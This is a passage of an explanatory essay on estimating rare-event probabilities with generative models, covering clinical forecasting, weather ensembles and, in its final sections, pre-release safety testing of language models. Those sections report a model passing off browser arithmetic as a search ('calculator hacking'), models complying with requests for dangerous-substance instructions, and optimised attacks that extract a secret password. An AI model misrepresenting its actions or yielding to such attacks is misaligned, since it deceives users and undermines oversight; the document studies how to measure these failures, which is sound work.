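Steered samples are good for estimating the probability of the event they were steered towards, but they lose an advantage of counting, which can use the same pool of samples to estimate many different events. If a proposal makes death common, its futures can in principle still be used to estimate the risk of readmission, but the weights needed may be extremely uneven.

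Iterative Unalignment also trains a separate proposal for each prompt. A hospital that did the same for eleven outcomes and 1,000 patients would need 11,000 training runs. At 18 minutes each, these would take about 136 days on one chip, even if each patient's future were only 50 tokens long. Training a single proposal for many patients would take less computation, but that proposal would have to keep the weights stable for all of them.

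Weighted ensembles lose less accuracy when the definition of the event changes, because every token still comes from the original model. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference probability from 0.0044% to 0.029%. Estimates from the existing weighted ensembles were within 15% of the new reference. Two methods that had steered generation towards the original event gave estimates about 60% too low, because they rarely generated stories that counted only under the wider definition.

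However, those two events overlap, which makes the samples easier to reuse. For an unrelated question, the uneven weights waste part of the pool. In the example with 500 promising and 500 ordinary continuations, the promising half carries only 1% of the total weight, so the 1,000 continuations are only as informative as about 510 ordinary ones. Repeating the process at every pause can reduce this number further.

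A hospital that forecasts many outcomes would therefore have to choose between using one pool of samples that gives poor estimates for rare events and steering the samples separately for each event. If developers are willing to train a network for a single outcome, they could also train it to give that outcome's probability directly.

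## Predicting the event directly, without sampling

Conventional risk models need no sampled futures, but they lack the flexibility to answer new questions. A developer can keep some of that flexibility by training one model on many different questions and giving it each question together with the patient's record. Chandak and colleagues built EveryQuery this way.

### Writing a question as input

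An EveryQuery question consists of an event and a time window. The event is a code from the records' vocabulary, and the window can begin and end either after a fixed delay or at another event. For example, death in hospital is written as "death, between now and discharge", and readmission as "admission, between discharge and 30 days later".

A question can also include conditions. For readmission, the user specifies that the patient does not die before discharge, and EveryQuery estimates the probability of readmission given that condition. The codes form a hierarchy, so a question about "discharge" covers discharge to any destination.

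The network processes the latest 256 events in the record, then any conditions, then the window, and produces a list of numbers, h. Another list, e_c, represents the code c. The probability of that code in the window is

p = σ(h · e_c + β_c), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the products. The constant β_c is learned separately for each code, and σ converts any number into a probability. Because h does not depend on the code, one run of the network gives a probability for every code in the vocabulary, for a given window and set of conditions.

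This calculation uses no random draws, so the same patient and question always give the same answer. The answer can be any value between 0 and 1, which avoids the ties at zero.

### Training on random questions

Chandak and colleagues built 5 million training examples. For each one, a program picked a random patient, a random moment in that patient's record and five random windows. Half of the windows ended at a random event and half after between one day and five years. The answers came from the rest of the real record. For every window, the model had to predict yes or no for every code. The Boston records had a vocabulary of 11,476 codes, so one example from them contained about 57,000 answers.

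The training minimizes log loss. Suppose a share π of the patients with a certain history have the event, and the model gives them all a probability of q. The average loss is

L(q) = −π ln(q) − (1 − π) ln(1 − q)

The slope of the expected loss, −π/q + (1 − π)/(1 − q), is zero only when q = π, so predicting the true probability gives the lowest loss. Each training patient has only one real future, but many patients have similar histories, and the model learns an average over them. Direct prediction does all its averaging during training, whereas counting averages K generated futures for each new patient. A direct prediction therefore has no sampling error. Any error it has is model error, which more computation on the patient will not reduce.

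### One calculation against 20 futures

For comparison, Chandak and colleagues trained an autoregressive model, MEDS-EIC-AR, on the same records and sampled 20 futures per patient.

| Records | Patients | Tasks | EveryQuery's average AUROC | Average gain over counting | Tasks on which EveryQuery scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, intensive care | 240,000 | 38 | 0.849 | 0.143 | 100% |
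| A large academic medical center, outpatients | 1.9 million | 100 | 0.836 | 0.127 | 94% |
| NWICU, intensive care | 24,000 | 27 | 0.866 | 0.016 | 67% |

The researchers report the first two gains as 14.3% and 12.7%, by which they mean percentage points of AUROC. The gain on NWICU, a smaller set of records from Northwestern, was not statistically significant.

EveryQuery's advantage tended to be larger for rarer events. The rank correlation between the advantage and the event's frequency was −0.35 in MIMIC-IV and −0.61 at the medical center, but +0.23 and not significant in NWICU. On randomly generated questions, the advantage grew with rarity in all three sets of records, and EveryQuery scored higher on 95% of the NWICU tasks. But EveryQuery was also trained on random questions, so they may favor it.

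Some of the 100 tasks at the medical center are nearly identical. Ten of them involve predicting whether a heart-failure patient will be admitted to hospital within a year, and they differ at most in a condition about one drug. Their scores differ by at most 0.001. The evidence for a link with rarity is therefore weaker than it would be with 100 unrelated tasks.

EveryQuery used 7.76 billion arithmetic operations per question, about 582 times fewer than the 4.52 trillion used for the 20 futures. Even a single future would take about 29 times as many as EveryQuery. But a pool of futures can answer further questions with almost no extra computation, so the totals would be equal if a hospital asked about 582 different windows for each patient.

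At the medical center, counting did better on six tasks. For an outpatient visit within a year, which 73% of patients had, EveryQuery's AUROC was 0.543 and counting's was 0.720. For an emergency visit within a year, EveryQuery scored 0.728 and counting scored 0.821. For an emergency visit within 30 days, EveryQuery scored 0.662 and counting scored 0.762. Only 2.5% of patients had an emergency visit within 30 days, so counting can do better even when the event is fairly uncommon.

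### A comparison with up to 256 futures

*Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sampling more futures would help the baselines catch up with RAVEN, another direct model. RAVEN learned from a dataset of about 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone, a New York health system. It predicts the whole set of codes that doctors will record at a patient's next visit. To predict heart failure in five years, a program sets the date of the next visit five years ahead, runs the network once and combines the scores of all the codes that define heart failure.

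The researchers compared RAVEN on seven diseases with three autoregressive baselines, which sampled 64 futures per prediction. RAVEN's average AUROC was 0.780 over two years and 0.752 over five, while the best baseline scored 0.662 and 0.659. They also varied the number of futures from 4 to 256 for five of the outcomes over five years. Most of the improvement came by 32 to 64 futures, much as with CoMET. At 256, the best baseline still scored below RAVEN on every outcome tested.

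Gao and colleagues conclude that sampling too few futures cannot explain RAVEN's advantage. This is convincing for the five-year outcomes, but they did not vary the number of futures for the two-year outcomes. Each disease is about a quarter to a third as common over two years, so sampling error should matter more there.

Two of the three baselines also have a flaw that sampling more futures cannot fix. They generate a visit every three months for every patient, so a healthy person who sees a doctor once a year gets four simulated visits a year. Each simulated visit has a chance of a new diagnosis, so the extra visits change the probability that counting estimates.

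### How much sampling error could explain

In both studies, the direct model and the baseline differ in more than how they produce a probability. EveryQuery's main network has about 22 million parameters, the baseline has 102 million, and the two have different training targets. EveryQuery's hierarchy also lets a rare code share information with related, more common codes, which could help most with rare events even if sampling error had no effect.

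We can calculate how large a gap sampling error could produce. The fifth column of the table gives the AUROC that counting would achieve if a baseline's exact probabilities were calibrated and ranked patients as well as the direct model did. The calculation assumes that patients' risks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For RAVEN, the last column gives the best of the three baselines.

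| Event | How common | Futures | AUROC of the direct model | Counting, if the baseline were equally good | Counting, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving intensive care within a day (EveryQuery, MIMIC-IV) | 39% | 20 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Starting the antibiotic meropenem within a day (EveryQuery, MIMIC-IV) | 0.8% | 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Heart failure within five years (RAVEN) | 4.2% | 64 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
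| Heart failure within two years (RAVEN) | 1.1% | 64 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Pancreatic cancer within two years (RAVEN) | 0.05% | 64 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

For leaving intensive care, sampling error accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.23 gap. The rest presumably comes from worse probabilities in the autoregressive model. Sampling error could account for about two-thirds of the gap for meropenem and nearly all of it for pancreatic cancer.

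With 64 sampled futures per patient and a risk of 0.05%, the expected number of futures containing the event is 0.03, so almost every patient gets an estimate of zero. One of the baselines had an AUROC of 0.496 for pancreatic cancer. We would expect that score if the cancer appeared in the sampled futures of none of the patients who developed it and 0.8% of those who didn't. Such a result is very weak evidence about whether the baseline's own probabilities were any good.

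The beta distribution is only a guess, and counting loses less if the risk is concentrated in a few patients. In MIMIC-IV, 1.5% of patients had a lactate level of 4 or more, a sign of shock, within six hours. Counting 20 sampled futures gave an AUROC of 0.938 for this event, almost the same as EveryQuery's 0.945. Many of these patients probably had a high level already, which would make them easy to identify.

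The NWICU results are another reason to doubt that sampling error explains everything. For low hemoglobin within a day, counting 20 futures gave an AUROC of 0.918 in NWICU and 0.727 in MIMIC-IV, while EveryQuery scored 0.920 and 0.801. The event was about half as common in NWICU, so if only sampling error mattered, counting would do better in MIMIC-IV. The hospitals and cutoffs differ, but counting's higher AUROC in NWICU is more likely to come from easier cases or a better model than from less sampling error.

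Counting beat EveryQuery on outpatient and emergency visits despite the sampling error, so the baseline's exact probabilities would probably have beaten EveryQuery by more. Direct training does not always win in other studies either. Lyu and colleagues matched the best of 144 directly trained configurations by counting 50 futures, although their model was worse at predicting death.

An older result favors direct training. In *Context Clues* (2024), estimates from 20 sampled futures were much worse than those from models fine-tuned on the outcome, and they did not beat the previous best model on any of three tasks. Both methods used the same family of models, but fine-tuning also added labelled examples of the outcome, so sampling may not explain the whole difference.

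### An experiment that would separate the causes

To isolate sampling error, researchers would have to keep one autoregressive model fixed and change only how they get a probability from it. They could count events in 20, 100, 1,000 and more sampled futures, and apply SCOPE and REACH to the same model and patients. If the scores all approach the same limit, that limit measures how good the model's own probabilities are. To complete the comparison, they could train a direct model on the same records and test it on the same patients.

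Sampling error would account for the gap between the 20-future score and the limit as the number of futures grows. Differences in training and design would account for the gap between that limit and the direct model's score. Suppose a direct model scored 0.90 and counting 20 futures scored 0.60. If the limit was 0.85, most of the difference would come from sampling error, but if it was 0.65, most would come from training and design.

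Solo and colleagues held their model fixed and found that, for the rare lab results, counting was still below its limit at 100 futures. They chose not to compare their methods with other kinds of prediction, so their experiment does not show how a direct model would have done.

A stricter version would train the direct model on futures generated by the autoregressive model instead of real ones. Both models would then estimate the same p, and the direct model could not do better by learning more from the real records.

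### Answers that contradict each other

Estimates from the same pool of sampled futures are automatically consistent with each other. A future in which the patient dies within 30 days is also one in which the patient dies within 90, so the 90-day estimate can never be lower than the 30-day estimate. A direct model calculates each estimate separately, so its estimates can be inconsistent.

Chandak and colleagues checked how often EveryQuery's probabilities are consistent with each other. An event's probability should not fall as the window grows longer, and EveryQuery's never fell by more than 0.001 for 98.5% of the combinations of patient and code in MIMIC-IV and 87.5% in NWICU. A broad code such as "discharge" should also be at least as likely as any specific code under it, which was true in 98.4% of comparisons in MIMIC-IV and 99.6% in NWICU.

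The tolerance of 0.001 makes the first check too easy for very rare events. If a patient's risk is below 0.1% for every window, the answers will pass in any order. For example, a fourfold drop from 0.08% to 0.02% would count as consistent.

RAVEN is much less consistent. Gao and colleagues used it to predict risk one, two, three, four and five years ahead. Depending on the disease, the predicted risk rose or stayed level throughout in only 20% to 47% of cases. One likely reason is that RAVEN predicts what doctors will record at a visit on a given date, rather than whether the disease will appear by that date. A first diagnosis can be less likely at a visit in year four than at one in year two, even though the total risk cannot fall over time.

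Contradictions matter when a program combines several answers. Chandak and colleagues use EveryQuery's probabilities at successive times to draw a curve of each patient's chance of remaining free of an event. The hazard depends on how fast the event's probability rises, so a fall would imply a negative hazard, which is impossible. A program could prevent this by never letting a later answer drop below an earlier one. But answers to questions with conditions must also satisfy other rules. For example, the risk of death should equal a weighted average of the risks with and without intensive care.

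Direct scores can also be far from the true probabilities. RAVEN adds up the raw scores of all the codes for a disease before converting the total into a probability. Dementia has about 50 codes, and the score of an unlikely code is negative, so adding them can push the probability almost to zero. Over two years, RAVEN's calibration error for dementia was 0.0075, the same as the share of cases with the disease. Adjusting the scores to match known outcomes reduced the average error across the diseases from 0.013 to 0.0009 without changing the ranking. But this adjustment requires recorded outcomes for each disease, which weakens the claim that the model needs no task-specific training.

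### Questions that do not fit

EveryQuery can answer only questions that fit its format. It has no direct way to ask for the number of visits in a year, or for two outpatient visits with the same diagnosis. A program can get around some of these limits by combining answers. For either of two codes, A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(B | not A)

A list of fourteen surgery codes would take up to fourteen such steps, unless one broader code covered exactly that list. The training examples had only five windows each, so the later steps would need longer questions than any EveryQuery was trained on. With a pool of sampled futures, a program only has to check each one for any of the fourteen codes.

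Ordinary language would allow a much wider range of questions. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, trained a language model to read a patient's notes and give probabilities for questions such as whether the patient will need dialysis. Training raised its AUROC from 0.699 to 0.799 on 500 test questions. About a quarter of those questions had the answer yes, so the test does not show how well the approach works for rare events.

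The model that Turtel and colleagues trained also writes out its reasoning before it gives a number. Its answer can therefore depend on randomly drawn words, which brings back some sampling error, and writing takes longer than running a network once. Without special training, results can be much worse. Gao and colleagues asked MedGemma-27B, a medical language model, to estimate the same risks as RAVEN and averaged 50 answers per question. Its average AUROC over two years was 0.659, about the same as the best counting baseline's.

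Predicting the event directly also produces no sampled futures to examine. If counting gives a high risk of death, a doctor can look at the sampled futures that end in death and see whether infections or bleeding usually come first. A developer can check whether the sampled futures look realistic.

### Rare events are still rare in the training records

Direct prediction, like sampling more futures, adds no information about how often a rare event happens. An event that affects one patient in 10,000 would occur in about 20 of MIMIC-IV's training patients and two of NWICU's. EveryQuery's 5 million training examples use each MIMIC-IV patient about 25 times, with different windows, but the event would still occur in only the same 20 or so patients.

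The published comparisons do not include risks this low. The rarest event in EveryQuery's hand-picked tasks had a frequency of 0.4%, and the researchers dropped random tasks with fewer than 40 cases.

RAVEN's result for pancreatic cancer comes closer, but it is uncertain because only 143 of about 284,000 test cases were positive. Its AUROC of 0.693 has a 95% interval of 0.637 to 0.745. Over five years there were only 82 positive cases, and four versions of RAVEN that differed only in how heavily training weighted repeated codes scored between 0.617 and 0.698. If the cancer was as common among the training patients as among the test patients, RAVEN trained on roughly 480 patients with it. A training set the size of NWICU's would include about 11 such patients.

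## How the limit appears in weather and language models

The error of a counted estimate depends only on K and p, so the same formula applies to hurricanes, chatbot replies and deaths in hospital. But whether the remedies help in another field depends on how much computing one sample takes, whether the model gives the event's probability at each step, and whether anything measurable shows the event getting closer.

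### Weather ensembles

A weather ensemble is a set of sampled futures. If 3 of 50 runs bring a storm to Miami, the forecast probability is 6%. With 50 runs, the estimate cannot fall between 0% and 2%.

Ensembles from AI models are often larger than that, but not always by much. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) shows storm tracks from an experimental 64-member version of WeatherNext 3, Google's newest weather model. Google DeepMind's cyclone model can generate up to 1,000 scenarios for a storm (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Google DeepMind научился предсказывать опасные ураганы на сутки раньше*). The largest of these ensembles, a research one described in *Huge Ensembles Part II* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2024), had 7,424 members for every day of summer 2023. They came from 29 separately trained networks, each started from 256 slightly different states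 of the atmosphere.

| Members | Resolution, in percentage points | Expected count, p = 1% | Expected count, p = 0.1% | Chance of no hits, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 64 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.064 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 37% |
| 7,424 | 0.013 | 74 | 7.4 | 0.06% |

Even with 7,424 members, the relative error for a one-in-1,000 event is about 37%. Reducing it to 10% would take 100,000 members. Each of Mahesh and colleagues' 15-day forecasts took about a minute and a half on an A100 chip, so 100,000 of them would take about ten hours on their 256 chips. Storage is also a problem, since the team saved only 12 variables per member and still filled about 2 petabytes over the summer.

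One weather forecast therefore takes far more computing time than simulating one patient, for whom Lyu and colleagues' intensive-care model produces 50 futures in 12 seconds. But a global ensemble covers every town on Earth and every kind of weather event at once, while a hospital needs a new pool of simulated futures for each patient. Thousands of chip-hours are easier to justify for a single forecast that millions of people use.

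Mahesh and colleagues also estimated how extreme a one-in-1,000 outcome would be. They compared the temperature that only one member in 1,000 exceeds, averaged over the world's land, across ensembles of different sizes. Smaller ensembles gave temperatures that were too low, and removing the bias took nearly all 7,424 members. The share of members above a fixed temperature is unbiased at any K, but the hottest of 100 members is usually cooler than the true one-in-1,000 level. Fitting a standard curve to the tail reduced the number of members needed to about 3,000.

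Forecasters often measure accuracy with the continuous ranked probability score, which hardly reflects any of this. It adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. For a calibrated ensemble, sampling K members multiplies the Brier score by 1 + 1/K, and therefore multiplies the continuous ranked probability score by the same factor. Going from 58 members to 7,424 can therefore improve the score by only 1.7%. Mahesh and colleagues measured a gain of less than about 5%.

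They found a clearer benefit when they scored only the part of the forecast above a high temperature threshold. In one forecast for Shreveport, Louisiana, 10 of 58 members (17%) in the small ensemble and 1,340 of 7,424 (18%) in the large one were above the threshold. The probabilities are almost equal, but ten members give little information about how hot it would get.

A larger ensemble also covers outcomes that a small one misses. Ten days before a humid heat wave in Kansas City, when the heat index reached 43 °C, no member of a leading conventional ensemble had both the temperature and the humidity that occurred. Some of the larger ensemble's 7,424 members did. Their share of the ensemble may still be the wrong probability, because all the members come from the same 29 networks, and adding starting states doesn't correct errors the networks share.

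### Why a weather model has no hazard to read

SCOPE and REACH work on health records because death is a token, and the model gives every token a probability. A weather model instead produces a map at each step. In Mahesh and colleagues' networks, the map holds 74 quantities at about a million grid points, but it has no entry for "above 40 °C in Kansas City". The probability of that event is the total probability of all the maps in which it occurs, which the network does not calculate.

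Calculating the hazard would not improve the estimate in their ensemble. Each network is deterministic, so a given map always leads to the same next map, and all the randomness is in the starting state and the choice of network. The hazard is therefore 0 or 1 at every step, and REACH would give exactly the same estimate as counting.

Other models draw the next map at random. GenCast is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a weather map is left. Its network learns which way to adjust the map at each step, but it doesn't output the probability of a range of outcomes. A program could draw 100 possible next maps at every point in the forecast and count how many cross the threshold, but this would still estimate the probability by counting and would take 100 times as much computation.

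A diffusion model can give a probability density for one complete map, but this takes a good deal of extra computation. The density is not the probability of an event, and it can be a poor guide to how extreme the map is. In *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) calculated densities for Antarctic temperature maps, including one from the March 2022 heat wave, which peaked 39 °C above normal. That map's density was ordinary for the time of year. Across the whole record, larger temperature anomalies did not get lower densities.

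If a model output a bell curve for tomorrow's temperature at one station, the area under the curve above the threshold would give the hazard directly. But many weather extremes are defined by averages, such as a week's average temperature. The hazard of an unusually hot week is close to zero until most of the week has passed, and by then the run is either already on a hot path or not. Most of the randomness would be in whether the run reaches that path, as with a medical event that follows a clear warning.

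### Splitting a heat wave into stages

Splitting can work for weather because weather passes through measurable stages on the way to an extreme. The obvious measure of progress toward a heat wave is the current temperature. This measure works for whole hot seasons but fails for a hot week, because today's temperature is a poor predictor of the temperature in three weeks.

In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) ran 400 simulations of July in PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model. At set times, a fast AI model forecast how hot the target week at the start of August would be in each run. The program used these forecasts as scores, copying the promising runs and stopping some of the others while keeping track of the weights. The forecast stands in for the ideal splitting score, v, which is the probability that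 the event will eventually happen.

Lancelin and colleagues compared the results with 50,000 ordinary simulations of heat waves in France and the American Midwest. Return periods, the average number of years between events, agreed up to the 50,000-year limit. Ordinary sampling with 400 runs was accurate only for return periods up to about 50 years. When they split on the current temperature, the estimates levelled off at return periods above about 100 years, which falsely suggested that heat waves could not get hotter.

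Counting would have needed more than 100 times as much computation to reach the same variance for a once-in-10,000-years heat wave in the Midwest. In France, the factor peaked at 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events. These figures are rough, especially for the rarest events, because the 50,000 reference runs contain about five 10,000-year heat waves and about one 50,000-year heat wave. The relative error of the reference is therefore 45% for 10,000-year heat waves and 100% for 50,000-year ones.

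The researchers also generated 50,000 futures with the AI model alone. Its estimates were wrong even for events that come once a decade, because it had learned from only 100 simulated years and did not reproduce the right average or spread. It was still good enough to rank unfinished runs. In the main method, the climate model generates every future, so the AI model's errors do not bias the probability.

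### Guided diffusion models

A diffusion model can also be steered while it removes the noise. Manshausen and colleagues at NVIDIA did this with cBottle, a model that generates a plausible state of the atmosphere for a given date and sea temperature. Here p is the probability that a random September map has a tropical cyclone near Miami, since cBottle does not forecast from today's weather. A second network scores each unfinished map for cyclones, and the program nudges the map towards a higher score. It then corrects for the nudging by importance sampling, using probability densities to calculate the weights.

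Each method generated about 4,700 maps. At the strictest setting for recognising a cyclone, ordinary sampling found 6 cyclones and guided sampling found 38. The relative error fell from 41% to 34%.

That is a small improvement for more than six times as many hits. With equal weights, 38 hits would have given a relative error of about 16%. The measured error was 34%, about what nine equally weighted hits would give. With guidance at full strength, practically every map contained a cyclone, but the weights varied so much that the researchers cut the guidance to a tenth of that.

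Each guided map with its weight also takes 33 times as much computation as an ordinary one. Counting could reduce its error from 41% to 34% with 1.45 times as many maps, so the guided method needs about 23 times as much computation for the same accuracy. Manshausen and colleagues acknowledge that drawing more ordinary samples currently takes less computation. They think faster ways to calculate the density could bring the factor of 33 down to 2 at best. Even then, counting would take less computation for this event, though perhaps not for a rarer one.

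NVIDIA's *Extreme Event Likelihoods with Guided Generative Models* reports a 25% reduction in standard error, but its conclusion gives the reduction as a third. The figures of 41% and 34% work out to a 17% reduction.

Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the extra computation in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They add random noise at every step, so each step is a draw from a bell curve. Guidance moves the curve's centre but not its width, and the ratio of the guided and unguided curves follows from numbers the program already has, so calculating the weights requires no extra run of the network. The method is also a form of sequential Monte Carlo, so it copies and drops maps before the weights become too uneven.

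For a threshold event, the method measures progress using the network's current estimate of the finished map. If the estimate is 2 °C below the threshold, the program can calculate which changes would bring it closer. In a test on hot and dry extremes in the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave, the method was between 9 and 1,413 times as fast as counting, for probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Guidance can therefore save time in a diffusion model, provided that the weights take little computation and stay fairly even.

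### Failures too rare for a test

Generating one reply from a language model takes much less computation than a weather forecast, so a developer can test a model on a million prompts. But users may then send it billions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request for one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would contain an average of 0.01 such prompts, so 99% of tests would contain none. Ten billion prompts from users would contain about 100.

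Finding no failures in a million test prompts is weak reassurance for a language model that will receive ten billion. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per million, or 30,000 failures in ten billion prompts.

OpenAI runs tests of this kind on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write a new one. A separate model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The method gives useful estimates for fairly common behaviour, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. However, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000.

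The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the rate after release was 35.2. Sampling explains little of this gap, because at the later rate a sample of 100,000 replies would contain about 35 cases and would almost never contain only two by chance. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which sampling more replies would not remove.

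### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that produces no harmful reply in a test may still have some chance of producing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to forecast failures that the test never showed. Let q be the probability that one particular prompt leads to the behaviour. They convert it to a score,

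ψ = −ln(−ln q)

and assume that, for the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

On this line, −ln q shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test, the riskiest of 100 prompts has q = 0.0001% and the riskiest of 1,000 has q = 0.01%. Then −ln q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two-thirds of its earlier value, and extending the line gives the other rows.

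| Prompts | −ln q for the riskiest prompt | q for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (test) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (test) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

None of the 1,000 test prompts is likely to produce the behaviour in a single reply, but the forecast is that the worst of a million prompts would produce it in about one of every 15 replies.

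Jones and colleagues tested this on four versions of Claude, using prompts that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest q among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

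In most of these tests, q was the probability of one exact sentence, which the model can compute in a single pass. But a harmful answer can have many wordings. To cover them, the researchers sampled 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 replies where too few prompts had any matches, and checked each reply for a keyword. The forecasts remained fairly accurate in this smaller test, but the researchers again had to estimate each prompt's q by counting samples, which gives poor estimates when q is small.

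Counting can also produce a tail where none exists. If 10,000 prompts all had q = 0.1% and each got 100 replies, about 90% of the prompts would show no harmful replies, but one or two would probably show three by chance. Those prompts would appear to have q = 3%, thirty times the true value, and a line through the ten highest scores would reflect only sampling error. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to measure q with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a later method of this kind that can estimate a q of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. With ordinary sampling, 500 replies would contain an average of 0.05 harmful ones.

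### When the worst prompts are of another kind

The extrapolation also assumes that the test and the users' prompts come from the same distribution, and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked the extrapolation only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, because reproducing a real deployment would be too expensive.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They used prompts marked as toxic and defined q as the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, the forecast of the highest q was too low. In one of the worse cases, the forecast was based on 250 prompts, and the highest q among 2,050 other prompts was about 60 times the forecast.

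A forecast can be too low when the most dangerous prompts are rare and the test happens to include none of them. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model has to keep a password secret and specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line fitted to its results describes only the ordinary attacks, even if it fits them well.

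Their analysis also explains why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the usual way of fitting the line to the ten highest scores gives too high a forecast on average. A developer can't rely on this bias as a safety margin, because on the WildChat prompts the other errors lowered the forecasts by more than the bias raised them.

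A forecast based only on common prompts cannot succeed if those prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose retraining the model until its highest risks follow the line. In the password game, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. The training needs large sets of prompts that include the rare kind, so it is useful mainly to a developer who already knows what kinds of attack to expect and wants later forecasts to take little compute.

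### Behaviour that no single token represents

Unlike a weather model, a language model gives the probability of every possible next token, so SCOPE and REACH work when the event is a particular token, such as an offensive word at the start of a reply. But most of the behaviour that worries developers is spread over a whole reply, and another model judges it at the end. Because no single token means "deceived the user", a program has no hazard to add up and no token to forbid.

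Measuring a behaviour by the probability of one token can miss much of it. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the risk of a leaked password by the probability that the reply begins with it. When they sampled 8,064 complete replies from a model with 4 billion parameters, 388 contained the password. In 170 of those (44%), it appeared only later in the reply, so the first-token measure would have missed them.

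A developer could also treat the grader's verdict as one last token and record the probability of "yes" instead of a yes or no. That would help with borderline replies. But if most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the result is little better than a count, because the program still has to draw a harmful reply by chance before it can record a high probability.

The remaining option is steering, which needs a measure that rises before the behaviour is complete. Eshra and colleagues could use splitting because a reply's length and repetitiveness both vary by degree. They score repetitiveness by how few of the reply's two-, three- and four-token sequences are distinct. Calculator hacking has no obvious intermediate stage, because the model either passes off its arithmetic as a search or it doesn't.
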